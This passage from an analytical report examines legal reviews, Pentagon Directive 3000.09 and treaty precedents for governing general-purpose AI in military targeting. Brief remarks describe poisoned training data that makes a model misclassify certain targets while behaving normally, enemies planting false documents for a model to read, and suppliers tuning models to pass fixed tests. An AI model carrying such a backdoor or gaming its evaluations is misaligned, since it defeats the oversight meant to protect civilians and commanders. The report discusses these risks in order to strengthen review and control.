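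The argument against requiring a review starts from the word "means", which lawyers once treated as little more than a synonym for weapons. A decision-support system informs a legal judgement without carrying it out. The commander must still verify the target under Article 57, so the law already applies to the decision. It is also hard to say which systems would need a review. One test that Buchan cites would require one for any surveillance system that collects and processes information used in targeting. Read literally, the test could cover a translation program or a spreadsheet. Yet Buchan excludes battlefield-mapping software, although targeting staff use maps all the time.

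Another objection is that a review might achieve little in practice. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) think Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36. They think the problem is less the systems' design than their use, especially the speed and volume of targeting. If they are right, a narrow review could certify a dangerous practice as lawful. This seems a better argument for reviewing the use along with the software than for having no review.

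Deciding which systems need a review also looks manageable. States could require a review whenever a system's output identifies, ranks or assesses particular people or objects that forces may then attack. This rule would cover the target-ranking model but not ordinary maps or office work. Whether it covered a model that summarises intelligence would depend on what the staff asked it to summarise, which is awkward but probably unavoidable with general-purpose AI. For states bound by Article 36, the case for reviewing target-ranking tools is stronger than the case against. The United States could adopt the same rule by changing its own policy.

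### Why the usual method fits badly

A reviewer of a new rifle knows how soldiers will use it and can have it tested on a range. The uses of a general-purpose model are much harder to predict because its users keep finding new ones. According to Assaad and Dorsey, Maven moved from video analysis to targeting through its operators' experiments. They call this "intention creep" and argue that such a shift should prompt a new review. But operators can experiment without buying anything new, so the lawyers may not hear of a new use until it has become routine.

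Testers also cannot cover everything a model might do. Suppose a headquarters uses one model for 20 kinds of task, each with one of five sets of documents and ten software tools that staff can switch on or off individually. The switches alone allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which makes 20 × 5 × 1,024 = 102,400 arrangements, not counting differences in prompt wording.

Testing a random sample of prompts provides only limited assurance. If testers try *n* prompts and see no serious error, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be nearly 1%, or about 100 serious errors a day for a command that sends 10,000 prompts a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tests. The result would also hold only for prompts like those in the sample, and an enemy who plants false documents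 for the model to read is trying to make its prompts different from those.

Updates raise the question of when a model counts as "new" and needs another review. The Tallinn Manual calls for one after "significant changes" but not after minor ones. Buchan takes a similar view. A drone made lighter so that it burns less fuel needs no new review, but software built to defend a network needs one if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their own networks. An update to a language model resembles neither example. The model's official function stays the same, but it may read Arabic place names better and handle contradictory reports worse. The reviewer cannot tell whether such a change is significant without repeating many of the tests, which are likely to be the expensive part of the review. Under the Pentagon's plan to field new models within 30 days of release, reviewers could have to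 repeat them several times a year.

The reviewer also depends on the supplier. Goussac and Liivoja note that private developers hold much of the necessary information and expertise, and that trade secrets, fear of liability and classification can keep them from the state. This matters most for faults that ordinary tests would miss. For example, someone who tampers with the training data could make a model misclassify certain targets while it performs normally on everything else.

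### The proposed remedies and their costs

Reviewers could assess each use instead of the model as a whole. The Lieber Institute recommends a "functional approach", in which reviewers ask what a system does and which legal rules govern that function, without focusing much on whether it counts as a weapon. This approach suits general-purpose AI well, but the number of uses is a problem. If lawyers spent one hour on each of the 100,000 agents that personnel made with GenAI.mil, the reviews would occupy 50 lawyers for a year.

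The military would therefore have to sort uses by risk. Shanahan proposes five levels, three for weapons and two for decision support. He classes a generative model that plans attacks as "critical" decision support, which needs thorough testing. He classes personnel and finance software as non-critical, which needs less. Under this scheme, most AI agents that do office work would not need a legal review. But a unit in a hurry would have a reason to describe its targeting tool as a research aid, so somebody outside the unit would have to check the labels.

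The obvious way to handle updates is to repeat the review, but governments and scholars differ on how often. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Under either approach, forces would have to keep using the approved version until the review of its successor was finished, losing weeks or months of better performance. Hegseth has already decided that delay is the greater risk. A less demanding compromise would be to run a fixed set of tests on every update and involve lawyers only if the results changed by more than an agreed amount. The tests would need to be replaced regularly, since suppliers could tune their models to pass them.

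A reviewer could also set conditions on how a model is used. For example, the reviewer might let a model suggest where to send a surveillance drone but forbid staff to copy its suggestions into a strike list. Such a condition is easy to write, but staff under pressure could easily ignore it. Engineers could enforce it by blocking the transfer in software, though they would have to maintain the block as the surrounding tools changed.

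Germany combines the legal review of cyber tools with operational planning and the duty to take precautions, a model that the Lieber Institute considers useful for AI. Lawyers then know the actual target and task, but they have less time, and Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field would always have the technical knowledge to review AI. The German approach would work best as a second check after specialists had tested the model at home. The specialists need the supplier's data for those tests, and Assaad and Dorsey want states to make proof of compliance a condition of purchase. This could raise prices and drive some suppliers away, but a government has the most leverage before it signs the contract.

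### What outsiders can learn about secret reviews

Lawyers can work out from public texts whether a state ought to review a model and what a competent review would examine, but not whether anyone reviewed Claude before analysts used it to flag targets, which version the reviewers tested, or what conditions they set. The lack of a published review proves nothing either way, because careful and careless departments both keep their reviews secret. Shanahan's account is better evidence of what happens in practice, but he retired in 2020, before the current generation of language models, and he was describing a system he had helped to run. Even a published approval would show only that forces could use a model lawfully in the expected conditions, and investigators would still have to find out how forces used it.

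Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states disclose how they conduct reviews, including when they review a system and which standards they apply, but keep the results secret. Some governments already do this to a degree. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a meeting in Geneva at which officials presented their national procedures for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The organisation Article 36, working with a Harvard law clinic, has gone further, suggesting that states consider publishing certain results and giving independent bodies a role in enforcement.

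Governments have a good reason to withhold full test results, which would show an enemy where a model fails. They have less reason to withhold the date of a review, the version of the model and the task it was approved for. A legislator could use those three facts to find out whether forces were using a model that nobody had reviewed for the task.

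## What military directives on AI require and which systems they reach

The Pentagon's most detailed policy on AI in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It adds rules on design, testing, training and approval to the ordinary legal review. The department first issued it in November 2012. A 2017 change to the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) only updated office titles and references. The current text dates from 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, described that revision as the first major update.

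Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. The experts it cited found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and thought the new text mainly turned a vague review process into one that officials could follow.

### Definitions and exemptions

Directive 3000.09 covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. They may search for possible targets, track them, suggest them to the operator and time the shot, provided a person decides what to attack. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means that they can engage targets without a person's approval, but a person can stop them.

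The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank is too general. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, so the drones search for them one by one. The definition does not settle whether the commander or the drones selected those tanks.

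General-purpose AI makes it harder to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. An armed drone that takes orders in ordinary language could work as either, with the same model and hardware. If an operator types "destroy the four trucks parked at the north gate", the operator has selected the targets, so the drone is working as a semi-autonomous weapon. It is working as an autonomous weapon if the order is "destroy any fuel trucks in this valley", because the drone has to select the targets. Engineers could block the second kind of order, but they would need software that recognised it in all its possible wordings.

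A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous if its makers or users intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. The drone in the example might therefore meet both definitions. The exemption from senior review depends on intention, so a service could qualify for it by forbidding the second kind of order in the drone's manual.

Several categories fall outside the directive altogether:

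- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include them in the directive. An AI agent that wipes an enemy's computers is therefore exempt, however little human supervision it has.

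The last exemption matters most for general-purpose AI. The directive uses the department's dictionary definition of "weapon system", which includes a weapon's "related equipment". A lawyer could argue either that a server supplying targets to a missile battery is related equipment or that it is a separate information system. The table shows how the directive would probably treat several uses of the same model.

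| What the model does | Probable status under Directive 3000.09 | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a report on GenAI.mil | Outside, because it is not a weapon system | No |
| Steers an unarmed surveillance drone | Outside, because the platform is unarmed | No |
| Deletes files on an enemy network | Outside, because it is a cyberspace capability | No |
| Flags buildings in Maven, from which an officer chooses | Unclear, but semi-autonomous at most | No |
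| Guides an armed drone to trucks that an operator chose | Inside, as semi-autonomous | No |
| Finds and chooses trucks for an armed drone to destroy | Inside, as autonomous | Yes |
| Directs a ship's guns at a salvo of missiles while an operator supervises | Inside, as autonomous | No, under an exception for defence |

The directive's rules on design, testing and training apply to Maven only if it counts as part of a weapon system. In that case they apply because the directive lists suggesting targets to an operator among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego raised this category in a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, asking how the directive's next version would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendation" systems as well as by autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026).

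*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that people still read the definition as if it covered only the drone or missile. It proposes to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would clearly cover a program on the ground that assigned targets to a swarm, but not Maven while an officer chooses each target. The paper also suggests a broader scope, covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but this might include software that decides which unit gets ammunition.

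### What human judgment means

Every weapon under the directive must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Neither clause requires a person to approve each strike. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) treats the supposed "human in the loop" requirement as a myth.

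Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, but officials have repeated the myth that it does. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". A senator who believed the official would think this safeguard was already in place and might see no reason to legislate for it.

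The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes human judgment as broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. According to a 2018 US government paper, the appropriate level of judgment can differ between functions of the same weapon. A commander could therefore exercise enough judgment by releasing a drone over a valley for thirty minutes, if they understood what it was likely to attack.

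That understanding is hard to gain with a language model. The directive calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Read strictly, this requirement might exclude every large model, since even the developers cannot fully explain why one gives a particular answer. But the word "appropriate" qualifies it too, and a supplier would probably argue that test results and a log of the model's outputs are enough.

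The limits on time and place are firmer. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator for input. Testers can check this by setting a boundary and counting how often the weapon crosses it. Engineers can enforce the boundary with simple software outside the model, which makes this one of the few clauses that work well for general-purpose AI.

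### Testing after each change

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, any further change must be tested to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides much of what this testing involves. The retesting rule would apply if a supplier replaced a drone's language model, so it partly addresses the problem of frequent updates for weapons.

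However, the method comes from older control software. Under the directive, testers look at a system's "operating states" and at the matrix that shows how it moves between them. An air-defence gun might have five states: off, standby, search, track and fire. Its matrix has 5 × 5 = 25 entries, and a tester can check them all. But a language model's next output depends on all the text before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, too many to check. Testers could apply the matrix to the drone as a whole, but two versions of the model could pass through the same states and still choose different trucks.

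A further test must show that engineers can reprogram the AI quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. The military can rewrite a commercial model's instructions or the software around it, but it usually depends on the supplier to retrain the model. If the fault comes from the model's training, the weapon may fail this test unless the supplier agrees in advance to help.

The directive gives no figure for how safe a weapon must be. It defines reducing failures as bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and leaves minimum thresholds to the under secretary for research and engineering. It also relies heavily on the testing director, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The cut would leave a smaller office to test more systems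 that change more often.

### The senior review and its waiver

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The officials check, among other things, that operators can exercise judgment, that lawyers have completed their review, and that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's data, surroundings and use. A working group of officials from policy, law, testing and the Joint Staff advises them.

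The main autonomous weapons exempt from this review are supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects, and ones that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Whether a weapon needs a new review therefore depends heavily on how officials word the approval. An update to the model could require one if they approved a single named version of Gemini, but may never require one if they approved any language model that reaches a certain test score.

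Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for leaving unclear who decides that a weapon needs senior review. In practice, the military service that wants the weapon makes the first judgement, because it has to submit the request. The working group gives advice when a service asks. The directive does call for written records of decisions that a weapon is exempt, which could help an auditor.

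The review also starts late for something as easy to try out as a language model. Formal development begins at a set milestone in the purchasing process, and the definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A drone unit could therefore experiment with an autonomous weapon, as Maven's operators did with targeting, and might become attached to it before the three officials reviewed it.

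In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. A weapon that receives a waiver must still meet the separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgment. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

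### The principles for all military AI

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles that apply to both combat and non-combat uses, including those Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Under these principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means, roughly, that people should stay accountable for it, limit unintended bias, understand how it works, test it, and be able to switch it off.

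The principle of reliability is the hardest to apply to general-purpose AI. It calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout the system's life. A translation tool could meet this standard, but a chatbot that the whole department can use for almost anything could meet it only if the department listed the permitted tasks and tested the model on each. If the department followed the principle strictly, it would constrain Maven more than the directive does, because the principle applies whether or not Maven is a weapon.

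In a May 2021 memo, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, users' trust in AI, how the department develops and buys it, requirements for new systems, cooperation with outsiders, and workforce training. The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of June 2022 divided these tenets into 64 lines of effort, mostly tasks for named offices, such as writing guidance or building tools. An office could complete its tasks without changing how a targeting officer uses a model's output.

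The principles have more force for weapons than for other AI. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway, and senior reviewers must check that it is. The directive also requires two offices to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". For other AI, the department relies on the memos and any later policies that repeat them. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

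### The legal force of directives, instructions and memos

A directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities, and the secretary or deputy secretary normally signs it. An instruction usually comes from an under secretary or an official of similar rank and explains how to carry out a policy. A memo can be anything from a reminder to an order for the whole department. All three can bind the people below the official who signs them, but none has the force of a statute. The signer's rank matters more than the type of document, so a memo from the secretary can override a directive that a deputy signed.

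Service members who disobey a lawful order or regulation can face a court-martial. But Directive 3000.09 assigns many of its duties to offices, which must oversee, coordinate or advise. It would be hard to prosecute anyone for failing at such a duty, for example by overseeing the development of test standards too slowly. Ordinary discipline, budgets and the secretary's interest in the subject probably matter more to compliance than the threat of prosecution.

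People outside the department have little power to enforce these documents. The White House memorandum of June 2026 expressly creates no right enforceable in court against the government. The department can also rewrite its directives without asking for public comment, because federal rulemaking law exempts military functions. The defense act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days after any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons, but this requirement does not let the committees stop the change.

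### What changed in 2026

Hegseth's January strategy gave Responsible AI a different meaning. Earlier documents used the term for accountability, testing and control. Hegseth used it to tell the department to avoid models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers limit lawful military uses. He ordered new benchmarks for objectivity and told the Chief Digital and AI Office to revise existing guidance to match. The strategy did not expressly repeal the five principles, and Directive 3000.09 still cites them, so an officer could find support for reading "responsible" as either well tested or free of a supplier's restrictions.

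The strategy's Barrier Removal Board may offer a second way around the senior review. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive the review, and only for urgent military need. Because the directive, not a statute, requires the review, the board could apparently waive it too. The duty to notify Congress covers waivers "issued under" the directive, so the department could argue that the duty does not extend to the board's waivers. There is no public evidence that the board has waived the review.

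President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09. It set few conditions for the new text, which must keep up with AI's capabilities, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policy. That policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" as well as rigorous testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change. Senator Gallego doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing one.

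No new version had appeared in public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, and no news outlet had reported that the department had issued one. The department could have finished a revision without publishing it, and NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest confirmed version. Meanwhile, the department is organising the forces that would use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare.

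The June memorandum, NSPM-11, also repealed National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance, which lasted less than two years, had banned some uses of AI, including removing humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and had required safeguards for other high-impact uses. NSPM-11 ordered officials to write a replacement policy within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120, but let them decide whether to publish those methods.

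One of its provisions could make general-purpose models easier to control. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The White House wanted to stop suppliers from disabling or weakening their products, but the rule would also stop them from quietly replacing a model that testers had already examined. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons.

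### The United Kingdom, NATO, China and Israel

The United Kingdom's main directive, JSP 936 on "dependable" AI, covers much more than Directive 3000.09. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024, and it applies to AI across the ministry, including decision support and office software. It builds on five ethical principles from 2022, requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a project, and refers the most serious ones to senior officials or ministers. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American phrase. A tool that ranks buildings would fall under JSP 936 whether or not it was part of a weapon. The ministry can rewrite the document, however, and outsiders seldom see how it applies the rules to a particular system.

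NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the American principles and share their weakness, because both call for each AI application to have well-defined uses. The NATO principles give allies a common vocabulary, but NATO has no authority to punish a member that ignores them.

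China has published diplomatic positions but no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In 2021 its government called for weapons to remain under human control. A 2022 Chinese paper proposed banning only autonomous weapons that meet all of these conditions: they are lethal, operate without human control at any stage, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would not be banned. The Chinese military's internal rules may be stricter or looser, and the published papers are poor evidence either way.

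Israel has not published a comprehensive directive on military AI either. When journalists reported on Lavender in 2024, the Israeli military said its directives require analysts to check independently whether each target meets the legal definition. This duty is more specific than any in the American directive, which does not clearly cover tools like Lavender. But the military released neither the directives nor any record of how analysts followed them.

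### Whether flexibility is a strength

Horowitz told NOTUS that his team drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technologies. It has done so in one respect, because it defines an autonomous weapon by what the machine does rather than how it is built, so a drone with a language model needed no new rule. Horowitz worries less than Gallego about the coming revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that might attack their own troops, but weaker reasons to avoid one that sometimes misidentifies a civilian house, since the harm falls on others.

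Human Rights Watch considers Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It objects that the policy leaves unclear who triggers a review and is valid only for a limited period. Events in 2026 support the second objection, because a president repealed one set of AI rules and ordered a rewrite of another in a single memorandum, and neither action required a vote in Congress. The annual review he ordered could keep the directive current, but it also gives each secretary a regular opportunity to loosen it.

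The two sides disagree less about the remedy than about the directive itself. Horowitz would welcome a law that permanently required human decisions about the use of force, and bills now before Congress would write parts of the directive into statute, making those rules harder to revoke. But if Congress copied the current text unchanged, it would also make the exemptions permanent, and Maven could continue to suggest targets without a senior review.

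## How treaties fared with earlier weapons and technologies

Treaties look like a safer way to set lasting limits on military AI than Pentagon directives, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own. Changing a treaty requires the consent of other parties. States have written treaties on new weapons since the nineteenth century, with very uneven results. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany dropped the rules on submarine warfare within a year but never used their large stocks of poison gas against each other on the battlefield.

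### What the compliance data show

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) examines when states comply with such rules, using data on interstate wars from 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. The data cover nine issues, including poison gas, bombing, prisoners, civilians and conduct at sea. Each observation records how one state treated one enemy on one issue, so Britain's treatment of German prisoners in the Second World War and Germany's treatment of British prisoners are separate observations. Coders judged how serious and frequent the violations were, whether leaders or individual soldiers were responsible, and how clearly the violations broke the law. Morrow turned these judgements into a four-level scale from full compliance to none.

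Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to how non-democracies behaved. Each side also tended to match its enemy's conduct, especially when both had ratified. Compliance was among the highest on poison gas and lowest on the treatment of civilians. Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, links these differences to how much opportunity individuals have to break a rule on their own. It is harder for a government to supervise every soldier who takes a prisoner than to keep its gas shells locked in a depot.

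No police force enforces these treaties, and Morrow (2009) argues in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that international law works only as far as the parties can enforce it on themselves. A treaty helps because each side learns from it what the other will regard as a violation, and ratification gives some indication of who means to comply. Both effects depend on seeing what the enemy does.

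Valentino, Huth and Croco, however, reported in 2006 that international law had done little to restrain the killing of civilians in interstate wars. Morrow's ranking of issues is consistent with their finding. This is discouraging for AI because the main worry about targeting software is that it will get civilians killed.

### Submarines and bombers

Individual cases help to explain these averages. The seven below differ in military value and in how easily rivals could check compliance.

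| Technology | Main rule | Military value | Can rivals check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 1936 London Protocol | High | Yes, from sinkings and survivors | Collapsed in 1939–41 |
| Bomber aircraft | 1907 Hague rule; 1923 draft, never adopted | High, in the view of air forces | Yes, after a raid | Collapsed in 1940 |
| Poison gas | 1925 ban on use; 1993 ban on possession | Moderate | Fairly well, with inspections | Mostly kept, with serious violations |
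| Nuclear material | 1968 treaty with inspections | Very high | Well at declared sites | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 protocol | Low | Poorly | No known widespread use |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 ban | Moderate, higher near a hostile border | Partly | Large reductions, then withdrawals |
| Cyber operations | Existing law, by interpretation | High | Poorly | Agreement on principles, continued attacks |

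The London Protocol applied the existing rules for surface ships to submarines. Unless a merchant ship resisted or refused to stop, a submarine could sink it only after putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. Nearly 50 states, including Germany, had accepted this by 1939. The rule was clear, but it took away most of the submarine's advantage. A submarine that surfaced to inspect a ship's papers was an easy target, and it had no room for the ship's passengers and crew.

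Reciprocity can lead countries to violate a treaty as well as to follow it. A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the Second World War. British merchant ships carried guns and reported submarines by radio, which weakened their claim to protection. In May 1940 the British navy ordered its own submarines to sink ships on sight in the waters off southern Norway, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 London protocol on submarine warfare, but did not base his sentence on those breaches because the British and Americans had done much the same.

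The law on bombing offers an even closer parallel to the claim that existing law already covers AI. In 1907, delegates at The Hague banned attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", and chose those words to include attacks from the air. The rule therefore applied to bombers before air forces had any. But it gave air forces little guidance, since nobody had settled whether a city far behind the front was "defended" if it had anti-aircraft guns around a factory. In 1923, a commission of jurists drafted more specific rules, which governments never adopted. The draft would have allowed bombing only of military objectives, and would have barred crews from bombing an objective if they could not hit it without bombarding civilians indiscriminately.

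In September 1939 Britain and Germany each promised President Roosevelt not to bomb civilians, provided their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month. British bombers began attacking German industry in May 1940, just after German bombers had destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. A British study in 1941 found that only a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In early 1942 the government responded by telling crews to aim at whole cities, which they could find, rather than concluding that its bombers were unable to obey the law at night. Measuring an error rate does not guarantee that anyone will take more care, and the same may be true of AI that flags targets.

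Jeffrey Legro compared submarines, bombing and gas in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He found that each military's own beliefs about how to fight predicted restraint better than the legal rules did. The German navy had built its strategy around submarines, whereas most armies regarded gas as a nuisance that slowed their advance. The Pentagon's leaders want the newest AI models in use within 30 days of release, so on Legro's account their attitude to AI is closer to the German navy's view of submarines in 1939 than to the armies' view of gas.

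### Lasers, mines and nuclear material

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. More than 100 states have joined, and no army is known to use such weapons widely. These states gave up little by joining, because soldiers still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that is a side effect of those uses. The ban also depends entirely on what a weapon was designed to do. Google did not design Gemini to choose targets, for example, so a treaty modelled on this protocol would miss nearly every general-purpose model that armed forces use.

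The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five parties that border Russia decided that keeping the ban was too risky. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

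These withdrawals were lawful, since the treaty lets a party leave on six months' notice. A state at war when the notice period ends must stay until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for. The withdrawals do not cancel more than twenty years of reductions, but they suggest that even a clear and successful ban may not survive when a state fears invasion by a neighbour outside the treaty. Many governments now describe AI in similar terms.

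Nuclear energy is in one sense a general-purpose technology, because the same material can fuel a power station or make a bomb. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their nuclear material. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and unannounced visits. Iraq still hid a weapons programme until 1991, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 after leaving the treaty.

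This kind of accounting relies on diverted plutonium leaving a shortfall, so it would not work for a language model, which can be copied without changing the original. Inspectors might be able to count the specialised chips that run large models and learn how much computing power a military has, but they would not learn whether it was using that power to process invoices or rank targets.

### Chemical weapons and the ban by purpose

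Chemicals are the best precedent for a rule on general-purpose AI because governments had to ban poison gas without banning the chemical industry. Their first attempt was too narrow. In an 1899 declaration, states agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gases. That wording did not cover the cylinders from which German troops released chlorine at Ypres in 1915.

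The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession, and many parties reserved the right to reply in kind. Peeler (2016), in *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, finds that such reciprocity was historically central to the law. It gave less protection to countries that could not retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iran, and each enemy had little or no ability to respond in kind when the attacks began.

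The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. It defines them through the general purpose criterion, under which all toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement. The convention also permits military uses that do not rely on the chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel.

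For example, a waterworks that needs five tonnes of chlorine a year may keep five tonnes in tanks. If it keeps 500 tonnes, the quantity no longer fits the stated purpose, and the owner has to explain the excess. If somebody puts a single tonne into bombs, that tonne is a chemical weapon, even though the chemical is unchanged.

The convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit. The ban itself extends beyond these lists. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the schedules, but the convention already prohibited it because of its purpose. The parties added Novichoks to the schedules the following year, which brought them under closer monitoring.

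Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover less than its ban does. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visits about 240 industrial sites in a normal year, concentrating on scheduled chemicals and on large plants that make certain other organic chemicals. Chlorine is in neither group, so the OPCW does not routinely count it. A party that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but none has ever done so. For most chemicals outside the routine inspections, the convention depends on national criminal law, export controls and investigation after an attack.

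The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. OPCW investigators later concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. They had bodies, cylinders and chemical traces as evidence. If an AI model wrongly flagged a house as a target and the house was bombed, investigators might find only an ordinary bomb crater, with no sign that a model had suggested the target.

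A large advantage of a general purpose criterion for AI is that it would apply to how a model is used, even if a company had built the model for the public or a headquarters had turned an office assistant into a targeting tool. It would also apply to new versions of a model.

But the chemical criterion relies on two things that AI lacks, one of which is quantity. A finance office and a targeting cell may use the same copy of Claude, so an inspector could not tell from finding it how it was being used. The inspector would have to look at what the model is connected to, which documents it receives and what its logs contain. Armed forces guard all of this closely, and they could change much of it before a visit.

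The criterion can extend a ban to new tools, but it also requires governments to agree first on which purpose to forbid. By the 1990s, nearly all governments accepted that nobody should fight with poison. They have not agreed that software should stay out of targeting, and many believe it makes attacks more accurate. A workable criterion for AI would have to forbid something narrower, such as letting a model decide on a nuclear launch or attack people without a human decision.

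### Cyber operations and the reinterpretation of existing law

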